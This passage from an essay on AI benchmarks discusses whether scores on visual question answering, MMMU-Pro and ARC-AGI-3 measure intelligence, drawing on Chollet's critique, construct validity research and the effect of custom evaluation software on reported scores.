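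An age also makes sense only if abilities arrive in roughly the same order. The workers judged that a toddler could answer "How many zebras are there?" but that "Is this a Flemish bricklaying pattern?" needs an adult. A model trained on text about architecture may answer the second question more easily. Zitnick and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "each person or machine has different competencies". Gemini 3 Pro, for example, correctly answered four fifths of the college-level questions in MMMU-Pro but did worse than six-year-olds on *BabyVision*, so no single age describes it.

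### Chollet's objection: skill can be bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued more broadly against measuring intelligence by scores. A system's skill at a task depends on its ability to learn, but also on the knowledge its designers built in and how much practice it had. With enough training data, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so the score reveals little about how the system would handle a task that neither it nor its developer had prepared for. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking its prior knowledge and experience into account.

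A model trained on VSI-Bench's templates improved almost as much without the videos as with them, and a text-only model outscored radiologists on ReXVQA. Both results are good examples of skill gained from training data, and neither is much evidence of general visual ability.

An article from the University of Sydney (2026) makes a similar argument about Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score had reached 38.3% by January 2026. It attributes the rise to developers optimizing their models for rankings, and concludes that the models have become better at that exam's kind of question without coming closer to human intelligence.

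That conclusion is too strong for the models of late 2026. Claude Opus and the Sol models improved by 17 to 21 points from one version to the next on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* before its questions were public. If developers had only prepared the models for known exams, scores on new kinds of question should have stayed flat. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar material, but not from practice on the benchmark.

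Chollet's own tests have followed the same path as the others. In 2019 he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each follow a new rule. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game, where it has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Research & Development World*.

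In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, after 95.0% on the second version and 98.5% on the first. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is close to the kind of evidence Chollet asked for, because it concerns how quickly the model learns something new. His objection still partly applies, because the score does not account for how much related training the model had, and efficient learning in a game may draw on extensive earlier practice with games.

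The same model failed nearly half the tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Someone who had seen only the ARC results would probably have expected it to answer correctly whether a car fits into a parking space. Learning unfamiliar games and reading everyday scenes appear to be separate enough abilities that a high score on one does not reliably predict a high score on the other.

### Does the score measure what its name promises?

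Researchers who design psychological tests call this problem construct validity. A construct is an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning, and a test is valid if its scores depend on that ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. They found frequent weaknesses in how designers defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks, and scored the results. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests comparing models. The same standards apply to visual question answering benchmarks.

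In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo and colleagues define intuitive visual reasoning, divide it into eleven parts, and give a margin of error for each model's score. They also had two other judge models re-mark five models' answers. All three judges agreed on more than 95% of the answers and ranked the five models in the same order.

The errors may not reflect a lack of the ability named. A model that fails because it cannot tell which way a person is facing may still have good intuition about what people do next. Giving the model a correct description of the positions and directions in the scene would help separate failures of perception from failures of intuition. If it then answered correctly, the original failure was one of perception. The experiment with tools is a partial version of this test, and its results support the view that perception accounts for a good share of the gap.

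MMMU-Pro tests vision together with expert knowledge of college subjects, so a model can improve its score by learning more chemistry. In blind tests, models from 2025 scored near 50% without the pictures, using knowledge and guesswork. Only a new blind test of the models that scored 89% in November 2026 could show how many of the added points came from better use of the pictures.

The word "intelligence" requires more evidence than either of these names. A designer would have to show that scores predict performance on many other tasks, including new ones, and that simpler explanations such as guessing or practice do not account for the scores. A visual benchmark could provide some of this evidence, but its questions all concern pictures and most have short answers, so they leave out much of what people usually mean by intelligence, such as pursuing a goal over several weeks.

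### What a narrow measure can still do

A test can be useful without measuring intelligence. If a model answers more of a fixed set of visual questions correctly than the previous version did, it has improved at something, even if the score does not show whether that was vision, knowledge or guessing.

This defense fits the founders' aims. Zitnick and colleagues wanted a task that would speed up AI research and track its progress, and they expected to revise it along the way. By that standard, the VQA dataset did well. It showed that networks in 2015 made little use of pictures, led to the balanced pairs of VQA v2, and distinguished stronger models from weaker ones for about six years, compared with about two for MMMU-Pro.

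Scores can track progress only while the test conditions stay the same, and tools have made that harder to ensure. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organizers' standard software for all models. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which, as Buntz explains, carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one step to the next. OpenAI says that the changes bring the test closer to real use and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The higher score is fair to report, since it shows what the model can do in a suitable setting. But comparing it with another model's score on the standard software would be misleading, because about 37 points of it come from the change in software.
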